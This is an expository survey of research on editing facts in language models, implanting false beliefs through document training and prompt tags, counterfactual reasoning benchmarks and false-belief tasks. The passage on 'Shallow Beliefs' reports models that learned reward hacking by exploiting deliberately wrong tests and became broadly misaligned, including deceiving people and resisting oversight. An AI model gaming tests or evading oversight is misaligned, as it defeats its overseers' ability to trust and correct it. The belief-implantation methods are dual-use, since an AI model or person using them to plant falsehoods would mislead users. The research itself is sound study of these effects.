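Newer methods do better, but the changes still spread unevenly. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits from RippleEdits to each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, JNO, plans the changes to related facts together and skips edits that look likely to fail. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 3 8B.

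| Method | Edited fact | Related facts that should change (three measures) | Facts that should stay the same (two measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 54, 37, 58 | 36, 36 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 61, 43, 63 | 56, 41 |
| JNO | 96 | 72, 58, 73 | 72, 64 |

These scores overstate how well edits spread on their own, because the researchers gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one. Even with this help, many consequences failed to appear. On the other hand, the researchers edited the model sequentially, so some of the damage to unrelated facts may have built up over hundreds of edits.

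The spread of an edit and the damage it does are hard to separate because both depend on overlap between facts. Huang and colleagues found that facts whose inputs were closer to the edited one were more likely to break. Related facts updated better when they were moderately close to the edited fact, but could update worse when the overlap was very strong and they needed different new answers. These are correlations, but they fit the formula above, in which a single change to a shared matrix moves every overlapping input in the same direction.

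### Twenty-four false facts

RippleEdits checks consequences one or two steps away. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use an implanted fact in more distant tasks, defend it, and represent it internally like something true. They call the combination belief depth. Their 24 facts fall into four classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
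| False version of an event the model may know about | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers tested whether the models would use a false belief by giving them practical tasks, questions about the belief's consequences, and rough numerical estimates to make. A model that believed cakes should be baked at a higher temperature than normal had to program a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false belief or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

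Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task, although egregious facts worked less well in the practical tasks. The false gravity law even affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the facts, partly because the method needs each fact as a short link between a subject and an object, and a story about a vote or a scientific discovery is hard to divide into such links. The pieces don't connect if they have too little context, but adding too much makes the edit attach to the surrounding words. Editing many more rewordings of each fact didn't help.

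False beliefs implanted by document training held up better than those implanted by prompting when the researchers challenged the models. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model gave the real result, while the document-trained model repeated the false one and described it as verified. In a longer debate, Claude Sonnet 4 argued that the story was implausible. The prompted model eventually admitted that its account didn't make sense, but the document-trained model explained the false result by citing rural turnout and legal strategy.

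Extra reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It rarely switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through. In one chain of thought, it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F. Past 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the experiment doesn't show what a model that can reason usefully for much longer would do.

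Document-trained models gave up many of their implanted facts when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The original model accepted false accounts from the same search tool about as readily, even when they contradicted facts it had learned. In this respect, implanted facts behave much like the stored facts in earlier tests of knowledge conflict, which were also overridden by authoritative documents.

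Document training was least successful with egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that relied on it. When models had to choose between full descriptions of the false world and the real one, neither prompting nor document training produced much belief in the egregious facts. Across all 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well document training worked.

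### What the internal states add

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal states. They trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false, though egregious facts were again the exception.

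The prompting result is a reason for caution about the probe. The prompted models abandoned these same facts when mildly challenged, so a state the probe classifies as true can't be enough for lasting belief. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones across many topics. They then tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods implanted through documents, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

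A detectable difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the fact. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which could have produced a difference of their own. When the researchers broke one probe into more interpretable parts, some concerned falsehood, others how normal a text seemed, and others hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore store some implanted facts a little like suppositions, despite being trained on thousands of documents that present them as real.

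### Pretending and believing

To test whether a document-trained model was only pretending to believe the falsehoods, Slocum and colleagues compared it with a model they had openly told to pretend. The pretending model reliably gave the false answers to direct questions, but gave far fewer when it was also told to examine its reasoning or when a false answer would have harmed someone. When harm was at stake, document-trained models kept the subtle falsehoods and the false versions of past events much more often than the pretending model did.

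Training can make a model believe a false claim or only teach it to pretend the claim is true when instructed. In one experiment, every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Before training, the model could tell from the notice that a document was untrustworthy, but the documents still implanted all but the egregiously false claims about as well as documents without the notice. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a false description was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers.

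So whether the model could tell the text was false mattered less than whether it was playing a role while it learned. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on pretence changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model's behaviour fits this explanation, though they haven't shown it in the network's internal workings. The finding also means that practice at reasoning from false premises needn't corrupt what a model believes, provided the examples clearly present the premises as pretence.

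Real belief is hard to contain, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants a model only to suppose something. A model given basic document training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for a neurological disease, could bring up the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar effect in the internal states of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared the states of trained and original models on the first few words of random web pages. Adding the average difference to a trained model's states made it write text resembling its training documents, even when it was asked for a joke about a barista.

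Models don't normally bring up ordinary baking facts in jokes. The researchers attribute the leak to training on documents that all share one topic. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of it, but sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages for the same reason. They also put a fixed tag at the top of each invented document so that the model would learn to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present.

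### A model that believes what a tag states

Document training also has the practical drawback that each new false fact needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any statement in a special tag in its system prompt. This would make a deeply held belief as easy to change as a supposition, since editing the text in the tag would change what the model believed.

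They had a language model invent about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and wrote documents that presupposed each one. In training, the tag contained a fact, and a document about that fact came after it. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. Some examples had true facts in the tag, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. Others had ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would behave normally when no relevant fact was present.

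The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that use the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on simple questions about new facts was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase from 100 to 10,000 facts added about 0.1. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact, except for events after its training data ended. It more often attributed those to the prompt, presumably because it had no other knowledge of them.

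Part of the increase comes from the model no longer mentioning the source. In a related test, the untrained model used the tagged fact in 30% of its answers, but used it without citing the prompt in only 8%. A person who says "according to the briefing" may believe the briefing, so the measure counts some honest answers as disbelief. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but never more than 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that training on a single fact worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, so size may not be the whole explanation. A tagged fact stays visible in the prompt, and a more capable model may be more likely to notice where it came from.

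Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage the citations, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. This raised the belief rate further, but they point out that it also trained the model on what they were measuring. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

The method often failed when the user challenged the model directly. The user first asked whether a tagged statement was accurate, then objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative sources. The untrained model defended the false statement to the end in 0.6% of conversations, the tag-trained model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models trained on a single fact defended it to the end more often.

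### Looking for signs of disbelief

Because the answers alone couldn't settle whether the model believed the tagged facts, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its internal states with a Jacobian lens. Converting a mid-network state directly into word scores, as in the work on GPT-2, gives only a rough picture, so the Jacobian lens first corrects for the layers still to come:

$$\text{word scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x_i^{\ell}).$$

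As before, $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ approximates how that state influences the final one, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and $U$ converts the result into a score for each word. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over the middle layers.

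At the end of the tag, the untrained model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The tag-trained model averaged 0.01 for both. A model trained on a single false fact also averaged 0.01 for that fact, but 0.32 for other false facts. By this measure, the tag-trained model processed new false facts the way the single-fact models processed the ones they were trained on.

This is evidence that the model was not privately labelling the facts as false, but it isn't direct evidence of belief. Training might instead have taught the model to stop checking what appears in the tag. Training lowered the count even for false statements that appeared in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which facts the model would defend when challenged. Afterwards, the model was less likely to defend facts with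 higher counts, although the relationship was moderate.

Sutradhar and Roger found a side effect in the models trained on a single fact. They had models complete the sentence "It is" with "real" or "fictional" for invented things such as the Ondari River and the mineral orrenite. The original model gave these less than a 1% chance of being real. Models trained on one false fact gave them 34% on average, and the tag-trained model gave them 12%. All of the models still recognised real things as real, and they were much better at identifying famous fictions such as Hogwarts as fictional. Learning one confident falsehood apparently made the models more likely to accept other unfamiliar things, which is the opposite of changing a single premise and keeping everything else fixed.

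### An implanted view that later training ignored

A belief should also affect what its holder learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) tested this using reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Earlier researchers had found that rewarding such cheating during training can make a model misbehave more widely, for example by deceiving people or resisting oversight. They had also found that telling the model in the training prompt that the cheating is acceptable in this case mostly prevents the wider misbehaviour, though the model still learns to cheat.

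Jose and Stastny tried to put the same reassurance into the model's weights. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. This was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per fact. The trained model passed tests adapted from that work. It endorsed the view, applied it to related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

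Next, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which rewarded cheating. The model became broadly misaligned, whereas little besides the cheating should have changed if the view had worked like the reassuring prompt. On a combined score from ten measures, where higher is worse, its four training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents or the reassuring prompt. The runs with the reassuring prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

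In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. After the model was then trained to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgments much more often. Training to cheat without the documents had no such effect. They conclude that training on documents can create a new association that shapes later learning, but has trouble overriding an existing one, in this case between cheating and bad character. They suspect that their documents even strengthened the existing association by teaching the model more about cheating.

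The prompt may have succeeded where the documents failed simply because it told the model that cheating was acceptable in the task it was doing. The documents defended cheating in general, and the model may not have applied that view to its own case. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that more specific documents might have worked better. They also tested only one model in one set of tasks, and the view they implanted is partly a value judgment, which a model may handle differently from a factual claim about concrete or baking.

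### What it takes to believe something

Slocum and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, for whom having a belief is largely a matter of behaving as the belief would predict. On this account, a model can believe something without any inner feeling of conviction. But it is clear whether a model believes something only when its different kinds of behaviour agree, and in these experiments they often don't. For example, a prompted model uses a false fact and then drops it, and the model in *Shallow Beliefs* defended a view that did not guide what it learned.

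People are inconsistent in similar ways. A nervous passenger may sincerely say that flying is safe, cite the statistics and still grip the armrest at take-off. It seems more accurate to say which of the passenger's reactions reflect the statistics than to say only that the passenger does or doesn't believe them. Similarly, when a language model passes one test of belief, that is weak evidence about how it will do on others. A developer who implants a belief to change how a model will learn has to test the model's later learning, because its answers in conversation could be misleading.

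Reasoning from a false premise requires less than believing it. The model has to use the premise wherever it is relevant, but it doesn't have to defend it against objections, and ideally it should be able to stop using it. By that standard, training the model on the inverse cube law partly succeeded. The model didn't count as believing the law because it could still recognise it as false, but a physicist working through the same hypothetical would recognise that too.

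## Inferring what would have happened under a different cause

Some false premises concern a single event whose outcome is already known. For example, a patient takes a drug and recovers, and the doctor wonders whether the patient would have recovered without it. Knowing how well the drug works on average isn't enough to answer this, because this patient may have been unusually strong, and the recovery is some evidence of that.

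Researchers usually state such questions with a structural causal model. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background conditions that nobody observed. For a cause $x$ and an effect $y$, the equations are

$$x := f_X(u_X), \qquad y := f_Y(x, u_Y),$$

where $u_X$ and $u_Y$ are the background conditions. The sign $:=$ shows the direction of influence. Changing $x$ changes $y$, but forcing $y$ to a new value leaves $x$ alone.

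Suppose a plant grows 2 centimetres for each litre of water, plus an amount $u$ that depends on its soil, so that $y = 2x + u$. One plant got 3 litres and grew 7 centimetres. How much would it have grown with 5 litres? Pearl's first step, abduction, uses the observed growth to find the soil's contribution, $7 - 2 \times 3 = 1$. The second, intervention, sets $x$ to 5 and keeps $u$ at 1. The third, prediction, calculates the growth as $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$ centimetres. A reasoner who skips the first step and assumes $u$ is 0 will answer 10, which would be correct for a plant in poorer soil.

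Pearl ranks causal questions on a three-rung ladder, which Vashishtha and colleagues illustrate with a lawn. The first question is whether the grass would be dry if we found the sprinkler off. The second is whether it would be dry if we made sure the sprinkler was off. The third is whether the grass would have been dry if the sprinkler had been off, given that the sprinkler is on and the grass is wet. Only the third requires the reasoner to work backwards from what happened.

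### Programs with a hidden number

In October 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues published a test that makes this backward step hard to avoid. The test gives a model a short program with a visible input $x$ and at least one hidden input $r$, along with the program's output for one value of $x$. The model must then determine what the program could have returned for another value of $x$ with $r$ unchanged. An easier version of each question reveals $r$.

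Sometimes several hidden values fit the observed result. For example, a program might multiply $x$ by a hidden whole number $r$, from 1 to 6, and return the remainder after dividing by 6. If it returned 4 when $x$ was 2, then $r$ was either 2 or 5. If $x$ had been 3, the program would have returned 0 with $r = 2$ or 3 with $r = 5$, so the full answer is "0 or 3".

The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave exactly the right set of answers. The last two rows are for copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on programs of the first type.

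| Model | Short if-else programs | Longer if-else programs | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76 | 90 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 69 | 78 | 48 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 59 | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 33 | 42 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 33 | 37 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 28 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked solutions | 59 | 42 | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 68 | 58 | 36 | 8 |

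Most models without reasoning training scored under 10% on the loops, but could score over 70% when given the hidden value $r$, so they could run the code but had trouble recovering $r$. Hiding $r$ also lowered the accuracy of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 25% to 40%. Some of this loss comes from incomplete lists of answers. o4-mini scored 91 on the short programs under a measure that gives partial credit.

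The gap was smaller in word problems, where GPT-4o fell from 93% to 69% and Llama 3.3 70B from 95% to 82%. Some of these problems can be solved without finding the hidden quantity. In one, Ravi pays $353.88 for 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unknown service fee per tray, and the solver has to calculate what 11 trays would have cost. The fee is $0.50 a tray, which gives $648.78. But dividing the total by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the same answer without finding the fee, because every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, which wouldn't be true if the fee were a flat charge per order.

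To see how the models went wrong, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning on the programs for execution (how accurate the calculations were) and planning (whether the model first worked backwards to $r$ and then forwards to the new output). Larger Qwen2.5 models executed better but didn't plan better, and the 7-billion-parameter model got higher planning ratings than the 32-billion one on three of the four program types. Some models assumed a convenient value for $r$, such as 3, because the problem otherwise looked too complex. The likely reason is that general training gives models a lot of practice at arithmetic and tracing code, but much less at inferring an unseen input from an output.

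However, the planning rating is too harsh. It gives the lowest mark to a model that starts by trying every possible value of $r$, which is a valid form of abduction if the model keeps only the values that fit. The automatic checker in *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) similarly finds all the hidden settings compatible with the observations and applies the change under each. A large model that calculates reliably may have less need for an elegant plan.

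### Copying solutions and being rewarded for answers

One trained version of Qwen2.5-7B learned by imitating worked solutions written by DeepSeek-Qwen 32B. The other tried problems itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when its set of answers was exactly right. Both improved greatly on the type of program they had practised. Imitation made the model slightly worse on loops and did not help with the word problems. Reinforcement learning improved the results on every type of problem, including the word problems, although the model had practised only on code.

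Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that models learn a shallow pattern from imitation but learn the strategy itself from reinforcement learning. The planning ratings support this, since they stayed high after reinforcement learning even on unfamiliar programs. But the model got 8% of loop problems right, so it can't yet use the strategy reliably on them. The ratings suggest that its main obstacle was now calculation.

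Which training method works better can also change as problems get harder. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with training models to give the answer directly. Reinforcement learning did better on small problems in which the causes fully determine the effects, but worse on problems that required models to infer a range of possible hidden conditions and average over them, weighted by probability. A doctor's question about a recovered patient is usually of this harder kind, because many states of health fit the same recovery.

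### Where models lose accuracy

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided counterfactual reasoning into four stages. A model had to pick out the relevant variables, draw the causal links between them, identify which variable the question changes, and work out the result. At each stage, the researchers supplied the correct answers to the earlier ones so that mistakes couldn't carry over. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, on problems from 11 existing collections covering text, images, arithmetic and code.

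Models drew the links well, with most scores above 90 out of 100, and usually spotted the change. They were less accurate at the first and last stages. GPT-5 scored between 69 and 88 on the final outcome, depending on the collection, and Llama 4 Scout scored between 39 and 64. At the first stage, models had particular trouble with mediators, the intermediate variables through which a cause acts. For example, if tutoring raises a student's exam score partly by making the student study longer, study time is a mediator.

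Texts often leave mediators unstated, so more than one answer can be reasonable. In one problem, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. A prompt that made models explore several lines of reasoning led to the answer "overexertion" instead. Yang and colleagues treat this as overthinking, but many doctors would accept the answer.

The study doesn't test abduction, because its formulas have no hidden conditions. In the tutoring example, a student from a low-income family studies 5 hours a week without a tutor and scores 78. The formulas use only the family's income and the tutoring to predict that, with a tutor, the student would study 9 hours and score 85. A full counterfactual would also use the actual score of 78. If students with the same background and study time usually score 70, this student probably has some other advantage and would keep it with a tutor.

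### Long chains of invented causes

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow causes they knew nothing about. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions each link five to nine events with invented names. In one, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The model must say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, and the absence of Druk sets off the rest of the chain.

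Half the answers are "yes", so guessing would score about 50%, and most of the models scored about that. All of them date from 2024 or earlier. Several gave the same answer to nearly every question. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 68%. Asking GPT-4o to write out a formal causal analysis raised its score from 53% to 76%. In a sample of the errors that remained across models, 86% came from working out the consequences incorrectly rather than from misreading the causes. On the question about Wrox, for example, one analysis listed the causal links correctly but then treated the absence of Druk as preventing Plog.

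Chen and colleagues then wrote a more structured prompt called CoIn. It has the model list the causes and known facts, infer what else must have been true, apply the change, compute one event at a time, and then check each value. With it, GPT-4o scored 89% and DeepSeek-V3 92%. Two doctoral students averaged 98% on 200 of the questions, which took them four hours. The prompt also contains worked examples, so the steps may not explain all of the improvement.

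Vashishtha and colleagues object to this test, as they do to base 9, because nothing is hidden. They are right about the Wrox question, which a solver can answer by setting Nuv to false and following the chain. The test therefore measures how carefully a model keeps track of the steps more than how well it performs abduction.

Newer models have done surprisingly badly on CounterBench. When Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) asked for one-word answers in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 50% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%, even with reasoning switched on. These models can probably follow eight links, since GPT-4o could do it with a good prompt. They may have read "causes" in the everyday sense, which allows an effect to have other, unmentioned causes, whereas the answer key assumes there are none. A high score may not be strong evidence of reasoning ability either, because a classifier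 that saw only surface features of the questions, such as their length and certain words, got 79% after training on a different test.

### When the causal story defies common sense

The tests so far mostly measure whether a model can do the inference. A separate difficulty is doing it when the causal story conflicts with what the model knows. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, lets researchers compare the two. It contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three rungs of Pearl's ladder, and a program computes each answer from a causal model. Some of the stories are sensible, some use nonsense words ("zory affects gwet"), and the anti-commonsense ones swap in an unrelated variable, so that the shape of a person's ears affects the tar in their lungs.

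In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) ran two small reasoning models on the full set and compared their results with published ones for GPT-4. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | Sensible | Nonsense | Anti-commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, guided step by step | 83 | 67 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 91 | 77 | 68 | 78 | 77 | 79 |
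| Qwen3-32B | 94 | 90 | 72 | 85 | 83 | 85 |

Each model scored more than 20 points lower on the third rung than on the first, but lost hardly any accuracy when the stories were nonsensical. Clarke and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.5 in 2026. With reasoning, it scored 95.2% on the anti-commonsense questions, 94.1% on the nonsense ones and 94.7% on newly generated questions.

Part of the explanation is that these stories are odd but don't suggest a tempting wrong answer. A model has no stored fact about how ears affect lungs that could replace the one in the prompt, but it has learned the usual meaning of a minus sign and can revert to it when a prompt redefines the symbol. The questions also ask the model to imagine a self-contained world, and Vamosi and Forkert told their models that answers might go against common sense. CLadder's "hard" questions contradict what models know more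 directly, by reversing the direction of the effects in the "easy" ones. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5% on the hard questions and 94.2% on the easy ones, so the reversal didn't lower its accuracy either.

These results look very different from GPT-5's near-chance score on the yes-or-no questions about rain and cacti. CLadder supplies every cause the model needs, so the model can answer without the rest of its knowledge. To answer the question about cacti, the model must disregard one stored fact about rain but still use others about deserts. Conflict with common sense seems to reduce accuracy most when a model needs its own knowledge to reach the answer.

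It is less certain that CLadder measures causal reasoning at all. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features of the questions that answered 87% of them correctly. When they removed the description of the causal links, the scores of five leading models fell by at most about 4 points. When they removed the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Removing the causal links gives weaker evidence than removing the probabilities, because a sensible guess about the missing links would often lead to the same answer. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the models have learned the test's patterns from copies of it online.

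Their classifier failed on one type of question, though. On counterfactuals in which the causes fully determine the effects, it scored 49%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 got 70% of these right without reasoning and 94% with it. The surface patterns the classifier found can't explain GPT-5.5's 94%, although a language model might pick up subtler ones. On this evidence, the best models of 2026 can handle small counterfactual problems with definite rules if they can reason before answering. The programs with hidden inputs are a harder test, and the models tested on them date from 2025 or earlier.

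### Whether next-token training is enough

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems like the one about the plant. Each sequence listed pairs of $x$ and $y$ that followed $y = \beta x + u$, with a different $u$ for each pair. It then pointed to one pair and gave a new value of $x$. The network had to predict the new $y$, which meant estimating $\beta$ from the whole list and taking $u$ from the chosen pair. The calculation reduces to

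$$y_{\text{new}} = y + \beta\,(x_{\text{new}} - x).$$

For the plant, this is $7 + 2 \times (5 - 3) = 11$. The network can copy the observed $y$ and adjust it, so it never has to compute $u$ separately.

A 12-layer network modelled on GPT-2 came close to the best possible accuracy. A transformer without attention heads learned nothing useful, as expected, since it cannot copy a number from earlier in the sequence. Spreading a fixed total of eight heads over more layers helped, as did more varied training data. Older recurrent networks, which carry information along a sequence without attention heads, also learned the task but needed more examples in each sequence.

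So a transformer can learn to do abduction, at least implicitly, by predicting how a sequence continues, but ordinary text may not teach it to. Miller and colleagues always trained their networks on the correct counterfactual answer, and scored them by how far their number was from it. Writers often speculate about what would have happened, but they almost never know, because nobody observes the outcome that didn't occur. With a program, a developer can compute that outcome by running it again with the same hidden input and a different visible one. Vashishtha and colleagues' reinforcement learning and *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* both use computed answers of this kind as rewards.

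## Predicting agents who believe something else

Suppose a tourist believes that Paris is in Italy. Predicting what the tourist will do takes the same four steps as reasoning from that premise, but the reasoner also has to keep the belief separate from the truth. The reasoner needs the belief to predict which train ticket the tourist will buy, and Paris's real location to predict what the tourist will find on arrival. Someone who only supposes that Paris is in Italy can ignore its real location until the exercise is over.

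If $b$ is what the agent believes, $g$ what the agent wants and $w$ how the world really is, the prediction has two parts:

$$\text{action} = d(b, g), \qquad \text{outcome} = r(\text{action}, w).$$

The truth has to stay out of the first part and come back in the second.

Agents also fail to draw some consequences of what they believe. A tourist who believes that Paris is in Italy may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in France, because they have never connected that belief to the fact that the tower is in Paris. Predicting agents well therefore sometimes means expecting them to miss a conclusion that follows from the premise.

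### How the truth leaks into a prediction

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others think and want "theory of mind", and since the 1980s they have tested it with false-belief tasks. In a version that researchers have given to language models, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes back without knowing that the cat was moved, and the model has to predict where he will look for it.

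At the start, the cat is in the basket and John believes it is there. When Mark moves it, the solver has to update the cat's location but not John's belief. To predict where John will look, the solver has to use that belief and answer the basket. If the next question is whether he finds the cat there, the solver has to use the cat's actual location and answer no.

When Mark moves the cat, the solver may wrongly update John's belief to match the cat's new location. Or it may correctly say that John thinks the cat is in the basket, but still predict that he will look in the box, where the cat really is. A test that asks only what John thinks would miss the second mistake.

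In this story, the prompt supplies the truth. If John instead believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the truth comes from the model's weights, and predicting what he will do involves a knowledge conflict.

### The user's false beliefs and Mary's

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test with 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. One of its 13 tasks gives a model a statement such as "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The models tested answered correctly for only 54.4% of the user's false beliefs, compared with about 81% when the false belief was someone else's.

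The published version of the study covered 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). When the statement began "Mary believes that", false beliefs lowered the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

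Conflict with stored knowledge can't be the only cause of the failure, because the stored fact is the same whether the user or Mary gets it wrong. Developers want chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and a model with that habit might treat a question about the user's belief as a request to check whether the belief is true. Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) by replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions in tests of ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

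When the user introduced a claim with "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. Fact-checking would produce this reversal, because a model that judges the claim false will tend to agree that the user doubts it.

The chains of thought fit the same explanation. In one, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, so it answered that the user did not suppose this. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify chains of thought, and it found this kind of fact-checking in about 43% of them. When the claim was false, the chains with fact-checking led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared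 with 76% for the others.

To find out whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers told the models that fact-checking was not their job. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models therefore failed mostly because they answered a different question, whether the claim was true, much as GPT-4o judged whether a syllogism's conclusion was true instead of whether it followed. False claims remained harder than true ones, on which the models reached 94.5% when told that fact-checking was not their job.

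The researchers also tried weakening the models' attention to the claim while they answered. This raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it had little effect on the other models or made them less accurate.

### Stating a belief and using it

Language models are much better at recognising what a person believes than at predicting what she will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

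The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For three models, it also shows the results when the prompt reminded the model of its own answer about what the person knew.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person does | The same, with reminder | Whether it was reasonable | The same, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
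| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | – | 65.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | – | 40.0 | – |

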